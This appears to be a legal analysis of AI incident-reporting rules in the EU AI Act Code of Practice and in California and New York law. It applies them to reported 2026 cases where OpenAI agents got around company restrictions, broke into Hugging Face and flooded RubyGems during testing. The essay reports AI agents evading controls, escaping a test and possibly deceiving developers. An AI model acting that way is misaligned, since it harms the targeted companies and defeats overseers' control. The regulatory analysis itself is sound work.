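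A signatory needs only to suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. The Code gives no percentage, so lawyers could argue about whether a 42% chance is enough. This lower standard applies to the causal link, but the deadline starts when the company is "aware" of its model's involvement. A company that thinks its model probably wrote a script might therefore claim that it isn't yet aware. That reading would be risky, because early reports are meant to warn the authorities before the investigation is over.

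The measure also doesn't specify whose knowledge starts the deadline. If a provider's lawyers give the police a suspect's chats on Monday and the safety team hears about them a month later, the AI Office could reasonably argue that the deadline started on Monday. A provider can avoid this dispute by having its lawyers tell the safety team the same day about any case that involves a death or serious injury.

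Companies can be tempted to delay reporting an incident until they fully understand it. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal before telling the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

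The Code's schedule allows for incomplete findings. After the initial report, a signatory sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident is resolved once the signatory has repaired the harm where possible and has assessed and reduced the related risks. If similar incidents follow within the reporting period, the signatory can include them in the reports on the first one, but the deadline for the first incident still applies.

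### Whether the rule rewards not looking

A reporting deadline that runs from when a provider becomes aware of an incident gives providers one more reason not to search hard. A company that keeps no logs and doesn't follow the news may never become aware of an incident, in which case the deadline never begins to run.

The Act partly addresses this by making incident tracking a separate duty. Suppose every national newspaper covers a trial which reveals that a chatbot helped a murderer, but the chatbot's provider only learns this from a journalist a year after the trial. The provider may have met its ten-day deadline, but the AI Office can still ask how it monitored the news and why it missed the trial.

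The duty to monitor answers the objection fairly well for public events but poorly for private injuries such as the pensioner's heart attack. In those cases, the provider can truthfully say that it reviewed the usual sources and found nothing. To show a failure, the AI Office would have to argue that the provider should have used its logs more, a method signatories have only promised to consider.

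Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem in laws that link reporting to risk assessments. If a law sets no minimum standard for the assessments, companies have a reason to skip them or do them badly. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that companies that find problems don't suffer for it. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. These could encourage companies to look for incidents, but the protection would need limits so that a company with no safeguards couldn't escape all consequences by reporting quickly.

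### The form and the five-year file

The European Commission's November 2025 reporting form gives providers a way to show that they comply with Article 55, as Digital Policy Alert explains. It is easy to confuse with the draft form for high-risk systems under Article 73, which the Commission presented that September in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

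Signatories must keep each document about an incident for five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. A signatory that investigated the July 2026 break-in would keep a report written that month until July 2031, and an analysis written in March 2027 until March 2032.

The five-year period covers only what the provider has already put in the file, not conversations it deleted after 30 days without copying them. A provider should therefore copy the relevant logs into the file as soon as it has a serious suspicion, even before it has decided whether to report.

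### California and New York

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California followed later that year with SB 53, which gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027 and set the ordinary deadline at 72 hours, according to Fischer and Presta.

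Few events will trigger these deadlines. Arnold and Llerena explain that the three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, and one of those three requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

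The two authors went through the fourth category for the Hugging Face break-in:

- Deception was arguable, because the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this.
- OpenAI had been testing hacking skills and had not set out to make its agents attack a real company, so the exception for tests arguably didn't apply.
- The higher risk of catastrophe was the hardest part to show, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

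They wrote this in July, before OpenAI reported finding little evidence that its agents had tried to deceive human reviewers. That finding further weakens the case for mandatory reporting. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state also said the break-in did not meet the threshold.

These reports require little more than a date and a short summary, so the work involved doesn't justify a high threshold. Arnold and Llerena also object that a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until somebody has investigated, and a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

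LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws also don't specify what evidence developers must keep. So a company could report an incident within 72 hours and still lose the logs. The EU Code's five-year rule is better, though GovAI wants regulators to list exactly which data developers must preserve.

A company can face legal trouble even if it had no duty to report an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, October). The attorney general then sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

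### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack to the EU?

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta say the attack arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident because it caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, violated no fundamental rights and did no serious damage to property. The article they link to in support is by Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, who conclude instead that the attack was reportable, though future incidents may not be.

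The best argument for a duty to report is that the Code sets a deadline specifically for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines also count such breaches as serious incidents, although Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding.

However, the Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity, and under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the harms listed in the Act. A theft of personal data might meet this condition, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported agent attacks did not expose personal data.

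The narrower reading seems slightly stronger on the wording alone. But it would mean that the AI Office might not hear about an agent that breaks into a company and steals only passwords, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rules. The Commission could clarify this by adding examples to its guidelines. A change to the definition itself would be binding, but the Commission can only propose one for the European Parliament and the Council to adopt.

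Future incidents could also fall outside the duty if they happen during research or development. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also defines a provider as somebody who places a model on the market. A company that tests a model but never releases it could therefore claim that it has no duties for that model.

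Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues instead that the Act may cover models a company never releases. The Code offers some support for a broader duty, since signatories promise to track incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" and the glossary counts a signatory's own use as use of a model. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to models the Act doesn't cover. In OpenAI's case, only one of the two models was a research model that the company never meant to release. A break-in by such a model alone would test the exemption more directly.

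GovAI recommends that laws explicitly cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. That would remove most of these arguments, but it would also lead to many more reports. Regulators would need to define a near miss narrowly, so that not every failed command in a test counts.

### The missing report on RubyGems

In September 2026, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

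If OpenAI is right about what its agents were doing, it can fairly argue that none of the harms in the Act occurred. The counterargument is that tens of thousands of packages forced RubyGems to stop new sign-ups. This caused real problems for the people who run it, but it is debatable whether it amounts to serious harm to property. If the agents did use the packages to attack other systems, not reporting would be much harder to justify.

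The deadline depends on the same dispute. The researchers published about a week before Euractiv's article. If OpenAI first learned of its agents' role from that publication, a five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach had passed by the time the article appeared, but a 15-day deadline for other serious harm had not. If OpenAI had found the activity earlier in its own records, the reporting period would have started then.

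OpenAI did not report the German wiki either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fall under the Code's deadlines for security breaches or serious harm. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading its duty to report fairly narrowly, since it reported only the most serious of its known incidents. That inference is reasonable, but with only three cases it is hard to tell whether OpenAI read the law narrowly or discovered incidents late.

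### The AI Office's requests, and a possible investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The question about how many incidents there had been is particularly useful because it covers incidents that a company had decided it didn't have to report. The answer still depends on how thoroughly the company has searched its records.

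An open letter that Uuk summarises called on EU leaders to build the capacity to check such answers independently. It argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The AI Office can already evaluate models and request documents, but to discover an incident that a company had missed, it would need staff who can search that company's logs.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some news reports already call these requests an investigation, but as of 6 December 2026 the Commission had not announced formal proceedings.

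If it does open them, it could fine each company up to 3% of its annual sales. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have doubted that the Act applies, because both companies' incidents happened during tests. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also reports doubts about the reach of the EU's powers. A case about risk assessment could settle whether the research exemption protects companies whose agents escape from a test, without deciding whether the Hugging Face attack was a serious incident. The next provider would then have to make its own judgement within five days.
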